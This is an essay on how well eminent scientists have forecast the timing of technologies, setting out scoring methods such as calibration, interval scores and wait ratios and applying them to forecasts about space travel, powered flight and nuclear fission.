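# How well eminent scientists have forecast the timing of transformative technologies

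## How to judge a forecast of when a technology will arrive

A timing forecast is a statement of when a defined event will happen, given as a date, a range of years, or a probability that the event will happen by a certain date. Scientists and engineers have made such forecasts about flying machines, nuclear energy, computers and, since the 1950s, artificial intelligence (AI). Several AI pioneers now offer ranges as wide as "5 to 20 years" for machines that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The public tends to listen most to eminent forecasters, meaning those with recognised standing as scientists or engineers. Enough of the older technologies have arrived to check how well eminent people forecast them. Checking requires some rules, because most of these people never put their forecasts in a form that a stranger could mark right or wrong.

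When Richard Woolley arrived in London in early January 1956 to become Astronomer Royal, the most senior title in British astronomy, reporters asked him about space travel. Pharos (1956), a columnist in *The Spectator*, wrote that week that Woolley had dismissed "all this talk of interplanetary travel" as "utter bilge". Twenty-one months later the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and people have quoted Woolley's remark as a failed forecast ever since.

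Accounts of Woolley's remark differ on what he forecast. Nigel Watson, in *Reaching for the Stars*, repeats a longer version in which Woolley doubted that anybody would "ever put up enough money to do such a thing". In a 2004 letter to *Times Higher Education*, Mike Dworetsky of University College London wrote that Woolley had called the *writing* about space travel bilge, and had said that a trip to the Moon "would cost as much as a major war". J. A. Terry and John Rudge, who had heard Woolley on the radio, told *New Scientist* much the same in 1995, and added that his estimate of the cost had turned out quite accurate. If Woolley meant that space travel was impossible, Sputnik proved him wrong in under two years. If he meant that nobody would pay, the American Moon programme proved him wrong from 1961. If he meant that it would cost as much as a war, he was roughly right, and if he was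 only complaining about the newspapers, he made no forecast.

The more charitable readings of Woolley's remark do not fully excuse him. In a 1936 *Nature* review of a book on rockets, he had called the idea of shooting them into space "essentially impracticable". According to a second-hand story in the Adam Smith Institute's *Reasons for optimism*, somebody asked him after Sputnik whether he stood by his remark, and he answered, "It depends what you mean by utter bilge."

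The size of Woolley's error also depends on what counts as space travel. Sputnik flew in 1957, a person first orbited the Earth in 1961, and two astronauts walked on the Moon in 1969. A milestone is the event a forecaster is trying to date, and each of these is a different one. Resolution means deciding whether and when a milestone was reached, using a test stated beforehand. Without such a test, people can defend a forecaster like Woolley by picking a late event or criticize him by picking an early one.

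### Four kinds of statement

A forecast that something is impossible gives no date, so waiting can never confirm it, though a single success by any method at any time refutes it. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could never learn the chemical make-up of the heavenly bodies. The spectroscope, which identifies elements from their light, later proved him wrong, and within fifty years of his death most of astronomy was astrophysics. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who gives this example in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), faults Comte for not allowing for instruments that nobody had imagined, rather than for failing to imagine the spectroscope itself.

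Saying that something cannot be done with present means is much safer than saying that it can never be done. It is a conditional forecast, one that holds only under a stated condition, so only a success with present means counts against it. People slide from this statement to the bolder one without noticing. Clarke quotes a biographer of Charles Babbage, the Victorian designer of a mechanical computer, who wrote around 1883 that the machine would "doubtless" remain a theoretical possibility for ever. The workshops of Babbage's day could not cut the gears accurately enough, and the biographer turned that fact into a claim about all future workshops. Money can also be the condition, as in "ten years, if funded". If nobody provides the money, the forecast lapses and should count as neither a hit nor a miss. The forecaster must have stated the condition at the time, since admirers can always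 find one afterwards.

A forecast that gives a date or a range can be wrong in two ways, because the technology can arrive earlier or later than predicted. About 1970, Clarke wrote in a Caltech magazine that within ten years the home would have a communications console with a screen, a camera and a keyboard, on which people would read the newspaper. He described the device well, but most households in rich countries had nothing like it until around the end of the century. If a forecast gives a single date, the judge also has to decide how large an error to allow, because nobody who says "1980" means that 1981 would prove them wrong.

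The last kind of forecast gives a probability by a date, such as "a 10% chance by 2040". Clarke came close to this in the same article when he wrote that ultra-intelligent machines would "probably" exist by 2001. They did not, but "probably" might mean 55% or 95%, and the miss counts much more heavily against him if he meant 95%. He also wrote that contact with intelligent extraterrestrials might come tomorrow or not for a thousand years, but would come one day. That is not a timing forecast in any useful sense, because it could never be proved wrong.

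### Calibration, sharpness and the price of a range

Statisticians judge forecasts that carry a probability by their calibration and sharpness. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results, so events that a forecaster gives a 90% chance should happen about nine times in ten. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast is. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) argues that a good forecaster is as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated.

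Suppose three people each forecast the same ten milestones, giving for each a range that they are 80% sure will contain the true date. Ann's ranges are forty years wide, and eight of the ten contain the date. Ben's are ten years wide, and eight also contain it. Carl's are four years wide, and only three do. Ann and Ben are both calibrated, but Ben's forecasts are more useful because they are sharper, meaning that his ranges are narrower. Carl's are the sharpest, but he is badly overconfident. The share of ranges that contain the outcome is called the coverage rate, which *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) describes as perhaps the most common test of such ranges.

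If the outcomes of ten forecasts are independent, a perfectly calibrated person giving 80% ranges will still have six or fewer outcomes fall within them about 12% of the time, so a score of six is weak evidence of poor calibration. Carl's score of three is much stronger evidence, because a calibrated person would do that badly less than once in a thousand sets of ten. This test is hard to apply to the historical cases, since most eminent scientists left one or two forecasts and hardly any of them attached a percentage.

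It is possible to put width and misses into a single number. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the standard method, the interval score, which they recommend for forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths. It works just as well for dates. For a range from $l$ to $u$ and a true date $y$, the score is the width, plus a penalty if the date falls outside:

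$$\text{score} = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times (\text{distance by which } y \text{ misses the range})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance of a miss that the forecaster allowed for, so it is 0.2 for an 80% range and the multiplier is 10. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ann gives "10 to 30 years" and Ben "10 to 15 years", both at 80%. If the technology arrives in year 14, each scores the width of their range, which is 20 for Ann and 5 for Ben. If it arrives in year 20, Ann still scores 20, but Ben has missed by five years and scores 5 + 10 × 5 = 55. They tie if it arrives at 16.5 years. Ben scores better if it arrives earlier, and Ann if it arrives later.

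Statisticians call this score proper because forecasters can expect to do best by reporting what they really believe, so padding a range for safety does not help them. The score requires a stated confidence because the penalty for a miss depends on it. With the same range and the same miss, Ben's total penalty would have been 25 if he had claimed 50% confidence and 105 if he had claimed 90%. When a scientist says "5 to 20 years" without giving a percentage, nobody can calculate the penalty.

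A single outcome cannot refute a probability of 10%, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. The outcome is still evidence. If one person gave an event a 10% chance and another gave it 50%, and it happens, the odds that the second had the better understanding go up fivefold. Refuting forecasts of 10% takes many outcomes. If twenty independent events each have a 10% chance, about two should happen, and the chance of eight or more is roughly 4 in 10,000. The exception is a probability of zero, which is what a scientist gives a technology by calling it impossible. A single occurrence refutes that forecast, and Bracher and colleagues note that the logarithmic score, another common measure, then falls to minus infinity.

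A decent score does not show that a forecaster was calibrated. Someone who gives heads a 50% chance on each of a hundred coin tosses gets the same total score whether fifty come up heads or all hundred do, even though in the second case the coin was plainly not fair. Judging calibration also requires checking how often the predicted events happened.

### The wait ratio, and milestones that have not happened

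Few of the old forecasts came with probabilities, so most of the historical comparison has to use a cruder measure, the wait ratio, which is the predicted wait divided by the actual wait. Suppose an engineer announced in 1950 that a certain machine would run by 1980, and it ran in 1965. The predicted wait was 30 years and the actual wait was 15, so the ratio is 2, meaning the engineer expected to wait twice as long as it took. If the engineer had said 1955, the ratio would have been 5 divided by 15, or about 0.33. A forecast that gives a range of dates has two ratios, one for each end, and the actual date fell within the range if the ratios lie on either side of 1. A forecast of "impossible" has no ratio because it has no predicted wait.

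Dividing the predicted wait by the actual wait makes a ten-year error count for more when the wait was twelve years than when it was a century. But the ratio also depends on when the forecast was made. A person who says "fifty years" one year before the event gets a ratio of 50, while someone who named the same year a decade earlier gets about 5.5. Both were wrong by 49 years, so the error in years belongs next to the ratio.

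Suppose the imaginary machine has still not run at the end of 2026. Seventy-six years have passed since the engineer forecast a thirty-year wait, so the ratio can be no higher than 30 divided by 76, or about 0.39, and that limit falls every year the machine does not run. The engineer was far too hopeful, but we don't yet know by how much. If a colleague said in 1950 that it would take a century, that forecast should go in the table as open, because 2050 has not yet arrived.

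Scoring only the forecasts of technologies that now exist always makes scientists as a group look more pessimistic than they were. The technologies that have not arrived are the ones with the longest waits, so many of the forecasts that were much too early were about them. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they also keep those patients in the analysis.

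### Eminent in what?

Woolley, a specialist on the Sun, was eminent in a field close to rocketry, but he did not build rockets. This matters because the term "leading scientist" covers people with very different knowledge. Some are eminent in the field they are forecasting, as the physicist Ernest Rutherford was on the atom. Others are eminent in another field, like an astronomer speaking about engines. Insiders, who work on the technology itself, may be famous or unknown.

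In the years before Sputnik, *Time* magazine reported a disagreement between two of these groups. The rocket designers thought a trip to the Moon needed only $4 billion and an effort like the one behind the atomic bomb. The British astronomer J. G. Porter granted that the general idea was "sound enough" but thought his engineering colleagues had overlooked some basic difficulties. The designers were right that money and effort would be enough, but they underestimated the cost by a factor of about six, before adjusting for inflation, since the Apollo programme cost about $25 billion. Woolley's comparison of the cost to that of a major war was a better estimate.

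Insiders also have a financial stake in the technologies they forecast. In June 1930 the president of the Detroit Aircraft Corporation counted about 180 American companies that owned aeroplanes and expected many hundreds by the end of the year. His company failed the following year, according to *The Future*, a selection of predictions from Scientific American's archive. Such a stake does not make a forecast wrong, but it is a reason to record who made it and what they stood to gain.

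### Why lists of bad predictions mislead

Most people know these forecasts from collections of famous blunders, which suffer badly from selection effects because editors pick forecasts that were striking and wrong and leave out measured doubts like Porter's. If a hundred eminent scientists make forecasts and ninety do well, an editor can still fill a page with the other ten, and the reader will see only failures.

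Correct forecasts are forgotten too. In October 1920, Scientific American predicted that engineers would eventually bridge the Golden Gate at San Francisco with a span of 4,000 to 5,000 feet. The bridge opened in 1937 with a main span of 4,200 feet. The same article said the Channel tunnel would probably be finished within a decade, but it took until 1994, a wait ratio of about 0.14. The article also made the nonsensical prediction that science would bring telepathy under control. An anthologist could make its writer look prescient or foolish by choosing which paragraph to quote.

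Other entries are garbled. Today in Science History's *Sir Harold Spencer Jones Quotes* prints "Space travel is bunk" under the name of Woolley's predecessor, who had left the post in 1955. It gives a date two weeks before Sputnik and no source. Dworetsky identifies the line as a paraphrase of Woolley's 1956 remark, credited to the wrong man. Each change made the story better, since the new version is shorter, is dated closer to the launch, and omits the sum of money. Some other famous lines have no known origin, including "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible," attributed to Lord Kelvin, and the world market for five computers, attributed to Thomas Watson of IBM.

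Readers can judge these forecasts more reliably by tracing each quotation to its earliest source and relying, where possible, on studies that recorded every forecast before anyone knew the outcome.

### Clarke's first law

The best-known theory of why eminent people get the future wrong comes from the same chapter of *Profiles of the Future*. Clarke wrote that when "a distinguished but elderly scientist" says something is possible, "he is almost certainly right", but when the scientist says it is impossible, "he is very probably wrong". By elderly he meant over thirty in physics, mathematics and astronautics, and perhaps over forty in other fields. Though he was joking about the ages, he seriously argued that these errors happen because too much knowledge can "clog the wheels of imagination". His main example was Rutherford, who had mastered his own subject.

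Clarke's examples are weak evidence because he chose them from forecasts that had failed. In the Caltech article, he also told of a British Post Office engineer who saw no need for telephones while there were messenger boys, and of a committee that rejected Gutenberg's printing press because hardly anybody could read. He gave no source for either story and admitted that the second was "perhaps apocryphal".

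Scientists have also made many correct claims that something is impossible, but these are unremarkable. *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes*, from Today in Science History, cites an 1851 paper in which Kelvin declared it impossible for a machine to carry heat from a colder body to a hotter one without outside help. This is a form of the second law of thermodynamics, and refrigerators still need a power supply. Kelvin was about 27, so he was not yet elderly by Clarke's definition, but physicists of every age have since repeated the claim and been right. A fair test of Clarke's law would have to count these correct claims.

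Clarke's law is also about possibility and includes no dates, so it doesn't cover an eminent enthusiast who is right that a machine can be built but fifty years off about when. The half about "possible" is almost impossible to refute because, like "it will happen one day", it sets no deadline. One can test the half about "impossible" by checking whether eminent doubters who gave a date or a range have wait ratios well above 1, and whether they did worse than less eminent people forecasting the same milestone at the same time.

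## Powered flight

On 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, Orville Wright flew a petrol-engined aeroplane for 12 seconds. His brother Wilbur flew it for 59 seconds later that day. Most historians count this as the first piloted powered flight, so it is the obvious milestone for forecasts about flying machines. The best-known doubters gave no dates, so they have no wait ratios, but some gave reasons that can be checked. Wilbur Wright was one of the few people who did name a number of years, and he was badly wrong twice.

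### What Lord Kelvin wrote and said

In December 1896 Baden Baden-Powell, a British army officer who experimented with man-lifting kites, invited Kelvin to join the Aeronautical Society. Kelvin declined in a three-sentence letter, which Today in Science History prints in full. He wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" and expected no good results from the trials he had heard of. He gave no argument or date. Taken literally, the letter describes his own beliefs and does not call anything impossible.

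He went much further in an interview that an American newspaper printed on 26 April 1902, when he was 77. He said that guiding an airship across the Atlantic was "not possible at all", that the aeroplane was no more practicable than the balloon, and that neither would "ever be practically successful". These quotations come through a reporter, so they are less reliable than the letter. He argued that no motive power could drive a balloon through the air. In a survey of the field, the American engineer Octave Chanute (1904) recorded that French army officers had already done this in 1885, at about 14 miles an hour, and had brought their airship back to its shed on five of seven public outings.

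The line "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible" still circulates under Lord Kelvin's name, though it can't be traced to a source. GreenBiz's *Quote for Sept. 22, 2010* (2010) dates it to 1895 and gives no reference. The line is harsher than his letter but fairly close to what he said in the interview.

Kelvin made a better forecast about wireless telegraphy that same week. The Spectator (1902) reported a speech he gave in New York on 22 April, in which he expected it to succeed across the oceans shortly. Guglielmo Marconi opened a regular transatlantic service in 1907. Kelvin had spent years working on the Atlantic telegraph cables but had never worked on flight.

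### Newcomb's square-cube argument

Simon Newcomb, the most celebrated American astronomer of his day, set out his reasoning in full, so we can find the mistake. He argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) from the square-cube law. Under this law, weight grows as the cube of length, but wing area grows only as the square. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine therefore multiplies its weight by eight and its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing must carry twice as much. Newcomb concluded that the first successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker and would carry "nothing heavier than an insect". To carry a man, inventors would need "some new metal or some new force".

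Newcomb returned to the subject in the magazine *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, and reprinted most of the article in his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). This time he imagined a flying machine small enough to fit in a watch-case and able to carry a button. He reckoned that a machine twice the size would carry two or three buttons, and certainly no more than four.

One can carry his example further. Suppose the little machine weighs 1 unit and its button weighs 4, so that the wings support 5 in all. At $s$ times the length the wings support $5s^2$ and the machine itself weighs $s^3$, which leaves a load of

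$$5s^2 - s^3$$

At double size, the spare lift is 12, or three buttons, in line with Newcomb's estimate. At three times the size it is 18, or four and a half buttons, and at four times it falls to 16. At five times, when the machine is as big as a dinner plate, the spare lift is zero and the machine can lift only itself.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that both machines fly at the same speed. The lift on a wing is

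$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,v^2 S\,C_L$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ the speed, $S$ the wing area and $C_L$ a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. Lift grows with the square of speed. The doubled machine needs eight times the lift from four times the area, so it has to fly about 41% faster. A machine ten times as long has to fly about 3.2 times as fast. A fully loaded Boeing 747 puts about a hundred times as much weight on each square foot of wing as the Wrights' 1903 machine did, and it cruises at more than ten times the speed.

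In the 1903 article, Newcomb granted that a wing ten feet square could hold up a man at no more than a few hundred feet a second. But he asked how anyone travelling at that speed would stop, and doubted that any inventor had "even put upon paper" a workable answer. A larger wing can carry the same weight at a lower speed. The Wrights' machine had about five times the wing area Newcomb imagined and flew at roughly 45 feet a second. Maxim had already described a way to land in *Natural and Artificial Flight*, written after his trials of 1894. The pilot would touch down while still moving forward and slide to a halt. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal had by then been landing gliders for years, and is said to have made more than 2,000 flights before he died in a crash in 1896.

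The second weak point is the assumption that a larger machine would have the same shape as a smaller one. Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that the law would not apply if a builder changed the design as the machine grew, in effect joining many small machines together. Newcomb accepted this and said that his law covered only machines "on the same model", but he did not see how anyone would combine the forces of so many machines. In 1901 he had pictured the wing as a stiff metal sheet a millimetre thick. A steel sheet of that thickness with the area of the Wrights' wings would weigh about 800 pounds. Their entire machine, with cloth stretched over a wooden frame and braced with wire, weighed about 600 pounds without the pilot.

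Newcomb was partly right about engines. Larger aeroplanes of the same shape do need engines with more power per pound. Power is drag multiplied by speed, so if drag rises in proportion to weight, a machine doubled in every dimension has 8 times the drag at 1.41 times the speed and needs about 11 times the power. Newcomb expected the doubled engine to give less than eight times. However, Maxim had found that engines of 200 to 400 horsepower could be lighter for their power than engines of one or two, and engines of every size were improving. By Chanute's figures, the steam engine of an 1852 French airship weighed 154 pounds per horsepower with its fittings, and the electric motor of the 1885 army airship about 130. The steam engine in an aeroplane that Clément Ader built for the French War Department in 1897 weighed about 7 pounds per horsepower. The Wrights' own petrol engine weighed roughly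 15 pounds per horsepower, so they did not need the best ratio available.

An experiment had disproved Newcomb's limit before he published it. In 1894 Hiram Maxim, an American-born inventor best known for his machine gun, ran an 8,000-pound steam aeroplane along a railway track in England. At 36 miles an hour the air was carrying its whole weight, and the lift then tore up about 100 feet of the guard rail that held the machine down. Newcomb knew about this experiment, but he took Maxim's failure to follow it up as a sign that the difficulties were insurmountable.

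Newcomb did make one large concession in October 1903, when he wrote that "quite likely the twentieth century is destined to see" people flying between continents faster than birds (Today in Science History, *Simon Newcomb Quotes*). He had in mind undiscovered natural forces, perhaps some control over gravity. Two British airmen did fly across the Atlantic in 1919, but in an aeroplane that used no such force. The 1906 reprint weakens the prediction, saying only that it is "not impossible" that the century will reveal such forces. The same book contains his most quoted claim, that the case against men flying "long distances" with known materials and known forms of force was as complete as a physical demonstration could be.

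Wilbur Wright had already flown 24 miles in a single flight on 5 October 1905, according to the Library of Congress timeline in *The Wilbur and Orville Wright Papers*. Newcomb had some excuse, because the Wrights were secretive and many people in 1906 did not believe them. In 1911 Harry Atwood flew in stages from St Louis to New York, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* contrasted the journey with Newcomb's claim. Newcomb is also said to have called flight by heavier-than-air machines "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", but this blunter remark has no known source.

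Joseph Le Conte, a geologist and naturalist at the University of California, had offered a similar argument from animals in *Popular Science Monthly* in November 1888. He wrote that no flying animal weighs much more than 50 pounds and that animals are more efficient than any engine, so no flying machine could weigh more than 50 pounds either. Because a machine with fuel and an operator would weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds, he concluded that a true flying machine was "physically impossible", though he softened this view in the 1890s. The Wrights' machine weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot, fifteen times his limit. Le Conte was wrong to treat the weight of the largest animals as a limit for machines, as Maxim's figures for land and sea show. The largest land animals weighed about 5 tons and the largest locomotives 60 to 80, while the largest whales weighed about 75 tons and ordinary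 Atlantic liners at least 4,000.

### What the builders expected

Samuel Langley, an astronomer and physicist who ran the Smithsonian Institution, was as eminent as any of the doubters. In 1896 his steam-driven models flew about three-quarters of a mile. He then wrote in *McClure's Magazine* that he had shown mechanical flight to be practicable and that others could develop it commercially. In the passage that Library of America reprints, he said that "the great universal highway overhead is now soon to be opened", but he gave no number of years. The Wrights flew about six and a half years after the article, and Langley's own full-sized machine failed on 7 October and 8 December 1903. He was right that flight was possible but badly underestimated the work that remained.

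Maxim was too optimistic about his own machine. He designed it to weigh 5,000 pounds and expected about 250 horsepower to drive it at 35 miles an hour. He had to strengthen so many parts that it ended up about 2,000 pounds heavier, and it needed much more power than he had expected. He also thought somebody might design an oil engine light enough for a flying machine, but he didn't say when. The Wrights did so with a petrol engine within a decade.

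Chanute, who had built gliders and advised the Wrights, thought that Maxim, Ader and Langley had all failed because their machines were not stable enough in the air. The Wrights had spent years learning to control gliders before they added an engine. The doubters had argued mostly about weight and power, problems that engineers had largely solved by 1897, and had said much less about control.

Even Chanute expected little of the aeroplane once it existed. On 30 December 1903, thirteen days after the first flight, he told a scientific meeting that flying machines would serve armies and sportsmen and might carry mail in special cases. He said they were "not to be thought of as commercial carriers" and would not lift a store of explosives. His reason was again the square-cube law. He accepted that faster machines would need smaller wings, but thought this would help too little to matter. An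 Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane in 1911, and by January 1914 an airline was selling seats on a scheduled flight in Florida.

The success of 1903 is weak evidence that insiders' forecasts can be trusted. People who thought flight impossible did not spend their money building flying machines, so the builders were almost all optimists, and optimists had been wrong for a long time. George Cayley, the English engineer who worked out the basic principles of the fixed-wing aeroplane, wrote in 1809 that he felt "perfectly confident" the art would "soon" be in everyday use. Even the first short flight was 94 years away. Langley also wrote "soon" in the 1890s, and his forecast looks far better mainly because he made it so much later.

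Journalists and novelists also made forecasts. On 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's first failure, an unsigned editorial in *The New York Times* put a working flying machine "one million to ten million years" away. The Wrights flew 69 days later. The figure was plainly a joke, but the writer also said that somebody must first change the relation between weight and strength in materials, a condition similar to Newcomb's point about a new metal. The novelist H. G. Wells, who had trained in biology, did much better in *Anticipations* (1901). He expected a successful aeroplane long before 2000 "and very probably before 1950". This was correct but imprecise, since 1950 was almost fifty years away.

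### Wilbur Wright's two forecasts

On 5 November 1908, accepting a gold medal from the Aéro Club de France in Paris, Wilbur Wright said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville "that men would not fly for 50 years". The brothers flew two years later, and Wilbur said the experience had made him refrain from all prediction since. The story is now popular in arguments about AI. The speech is the only evidence for the 1901 remark, so its exact words and month are unknown, and Wilbur was recalling a private conversation seven years later before a friendly audience.

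That last part was untrue, because on 16 October 1903 Wilbur wrote from the Wrights' camp, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1903), that barring accidents he and Orville were sure to "have done something before we break camp". They made their first powered flights two months later. "Something" is a loose milestone, but the letter shows that he could judge a half-built machine in front of him much better than the prospects of flight in general.

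Wilbur's next forecast was that nobody else would reach an "independent solution" of the problem of flight in under five years. He stood by it in another letter to Chanute, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1908), dated 1 January. The forecast seems to go back to a letter of October 1906, in which biographers quote him as giving less than one chance in a hundred that anybody else would have a practically useful machine within five years. If that quotation is accurate, it is one of the very few forecasts in this history with a probability attached. Louis Blériot flew the English Channel in July 1909, more than two years before the five years were up. Somebody who had given the same event an even chance would have assigned it at least fifty times the probability that Wilbur did.

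Wilbur Wright's French rivals had been too optimistic. By his account, three leading figures in French aviation, Ernest Archdeacon, Alberto Santos-Dumont and Ferdinand Ferber, predicted about the beginning of 1906 that Frenchmen would surpass the Wrights' feats within three months. According to Dayton History Books, no French powered aeroplane flew until late October 1906. Wilbur was confident that his own forecast would outlast "several fresh crops of French predictions".

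Twelve days later, on 13 January 1908, Henri Farman won the Deutsch-Archdeacon prize of £2,000 near Paris. According to *The Progress of Aviation*, a New Zealand editorial from the following month, the pilot had to cross a starting line between two poles, fly out 500 metres, turn round a post and come back. Farman had already failed three times. Wilbur had flown a full circle in September 1904, so Farman was still catching up with him. French pilots did not beat the 24-mile (39-kilometre) flight of 1905 until October 1908, when Farman flew about 40 kilometres.

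Whether Farman's flight proves Wilbur wrong depends on what "independent" means. French experimenters had borrowed from the Wrights. Chanute had described the brothers' 1902 glider in France, and Robert Esnault-Pelterie built a copy from the description in 1904 and reported the same performance, according to Dayton History Books. Archdeacon saw nothing wrong with copying. In remarks of November 1907, translated in an editor's note to *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (1908), he said that the first aviators would use only known devices and that nobody could stop engineers from copying the best machines "from A to Z".

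Wilbur Wright could not easily use this defence. Farman's aeroplane came from the workshop of the Voisin brothers, who had boasted in 1907 that they could draw the Wrights' machine to scale, but in the same New Year letter Wright told Chanute that he had not seen any of "our machines" come out of their shop. He was right, because Farman's aeroplane lacked the Wrights' central invention, a way of twisting the wings to control roll, and Farman had to skid round the post using his rudder. One could argue instead that a machine without roll control did not solve the flying problem. That defence works for January 1908 but not for 1911, by which time several builders were selling machines with roll control.

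The table gives wait ratios for the forecasts that named a length of time. It gives two ratios where people could reasonably disagree about the milestone.

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, 1901: men will fly | 50 years | 2 to 3 years, depending on the month | 17 to 25 |
| *New York Times* editorial, October 1903: a working flying machine | 1 to 10 million years | 69 days | over 5 million |
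| Archdeacon and others, about January 1906: France surpasses the Wrights | 3 months | 2 years (Farman's circuit) or 2¾ years (24 miles beaten) | 0.12 or 0.09 |
| Wilbur Wright, probably October 1906: an independent solution | at least 5 years | 1¼ years (Farman's circuit) or 2¾ years (Channel crossing) | at least 4 or 1.8 |

The later errors suited the interests of the people who made them. The Wrights were trying to sell a secret machine to governments at a high price, and could hold out longer if no rival was close. The French wanted to show that the Wrights' lead was small, and Archdeacon said openly that any government paying a million francs for their invention would be wasting its money. Chanute, who had no machine to sell, wrote back to Wilbur on 4 January 1908 that he was glad to hear the competition was less threatening than he had feared. Farman flew his circuit nine days later.

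## Energy from nuclear fission

On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started, controlled and shut down the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction beneath a grandstand in Chicago. The energy came from fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, which two chemists in Berlin had discovered four years earlier. Scientists had been arguing about atomic energy since about 1903, so they made most of their forecasts before any of them knew how such a machine would work. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) traced the argument through lectures, letters and newspapers, and found past and future Nobel laureates on both sides.

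### Hopes and doubts before the war

In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings. Frederick Soddy, a British chemist who had studied radioactivity with Ernest Rutherford, reasoned that all heavy atoms probably held a store of energy like radium's. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Mystery of the Atom* (2014) quotes his 1904 lecture to army engineers, in which he said that whoever learned to release it would possess "a weapon by which he could destroy the earth if he chose". In 1915 he told another audience that nobody knew how to do this, "not yet". Soddy set no date, and he pictured people speeding up natural radioactive decay, which nobody has managed on a useful scale.

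Francis Aston, who weighed atoms more accurately than anyone before him, considered a different route, the fusion of hydrogen into helium. Four hydrogen atoms weigh slightly more than one helium atom, so by Einstein's equation $E = mc^2$ fusing them releases the difference as energy. Aston estimated in 1922 that converting the hydrogen in a pint of water would drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. Fusion has its own history of missed forecasts. Frédéric Joliot-Curie came closer to the method that worked. In his 1935 Nobel lecture, he said he expected scientists to learn how to set off explosive transformations of the elements, which he called "veritable chemical chain reactions".

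The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky was unusual in naming a span of time. He wrote in 1922 that people would inevitably gain control of atomic energy, and that this could happen "in the near future" or "after a century". It happened twenty years later, which was within his range and gives a wait ratio of 5 at the far end, but almost any date his readers might live to see would also have been within it. A government could have learned from his forecast that atomic weapons deserved some thought, but not when to start thinking about them.

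In 1924 the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane gave no date, but he expected people to release useful amounts of nuclear energy only after they had travelled to the Moon. The Chicago reactor started up 27 years before the first Moon landing.

The most accurate dates came from H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, which he wrote in 1913 after reading Soddy. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and recalled in his *Reminiscences* (1968) that, in the novel, scientists discover artificial radioactivity in 1933 and a world war is fought with atomic bombs in 1956. The actual discovery came in January 1934 and the bombs in 1945, so the wait ratio for the bombs is about 1.3. However, Wells was writing fiction, and people remember these dates because they turned out nearly right.

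Robert Millikan, the Nobel laureate who led the California Institute of Technology, thought that Soddy had frightened the public needlessly. He argued in 1928 that only the heaviest elements release energy when they break up, and that these make up less than one percent of all matter. He was right about which elements release energy that way, but their scarcity did not make the available energy small. Badash and colleagues point out that even one percent of the Earth's crust would be an enormous quantity. Uranium is much scarcer than that, yet complete fission of one kilogram yields about as much heat as burning 2,700 tonnes of coal. Millikan also made a religious argument in 1930, writing that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork".

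Other eminent physicists became more doubtful as the first reactor came nearer. In 1920 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington had wondered whether people would one day learn to release the energy that heats the stars, but by 1935 he thought that its practical use could be no "more than a dream for idle moments". In December 1934 a Pittsburgh newspaper reported a visit by Albert Einstein under the headline "Atom Energy Hope is Spiked by Einstein". The wording was the newspaper's, but *Newsweek* later credited him with comparing the bombardment of atoms to shooting birds in the dark where there are few birds. Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the atom, told the Royal Danish Academy in January 1936 that practical nuclear energy seemed "remoter" the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. The first reactor was less than seven years away, but the reactions that Bohr and his colleagues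 were learning about could never have supplied its energy.

### What Rutherford called moonshine

Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, was the most eminent doubter. In 1932 two physicists at his Cambridge laboratory, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei in two. Newspapers promised an end to manual labour. Rutherford replied at the British Association's meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that anyone who claimed people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was "talking moonshine".

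In that form, which American newspapers printed the next day, the remark is a conditional forecast and was true. A footnote to Szilard's memoir gives two versions that leave out the condition. According to *Nature*, Rutherford warned that day that hopes of power from changing one element into another were "the merest moonshine". A 1939 biography quotes him as saying that commercially valuable control of atomic energy was something "we are not likely ever to be able" to achieve. If he also said that, he made a second forecast, which the first reactor undermined just over nine years later.

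His reasoning is easy to check. Physicists measure these energies in electron volts, the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. By the figures Rutherford gave in a 1936 lecture, splitting a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electron volts (MeV), but only about one proton in 100 million caused a reaction. If each proton carries 1 MeV, the energy released for each unit of energy supplied is

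$$\frac{17}{100{,}000{,}000 \times 1} = 1.7 \times 10^{-7}$$

The experimenters therefore put in about six million times as much energy as they got out. To break even, they would have needed one proton in 17 to hit. Slower protons took less energy to accelerate but hit less often. Even if 20,000-volt protons had hit as often as the fast ones, the experimenters would have put in more than 100,000 times as much energy as they got out.

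Ernest Lawrence, who was building the world's most powerful accelerators at Berkeley, answered Rutherford that this was "purely a matter of marksmanship". He was wrong because a proton moving through solid matter, however well aimed, loses its energy to the electrons around the nuclei and nearly always stops before it reaches a nucleus. No accelerator has ever produced surplus energy by splitting lithium.

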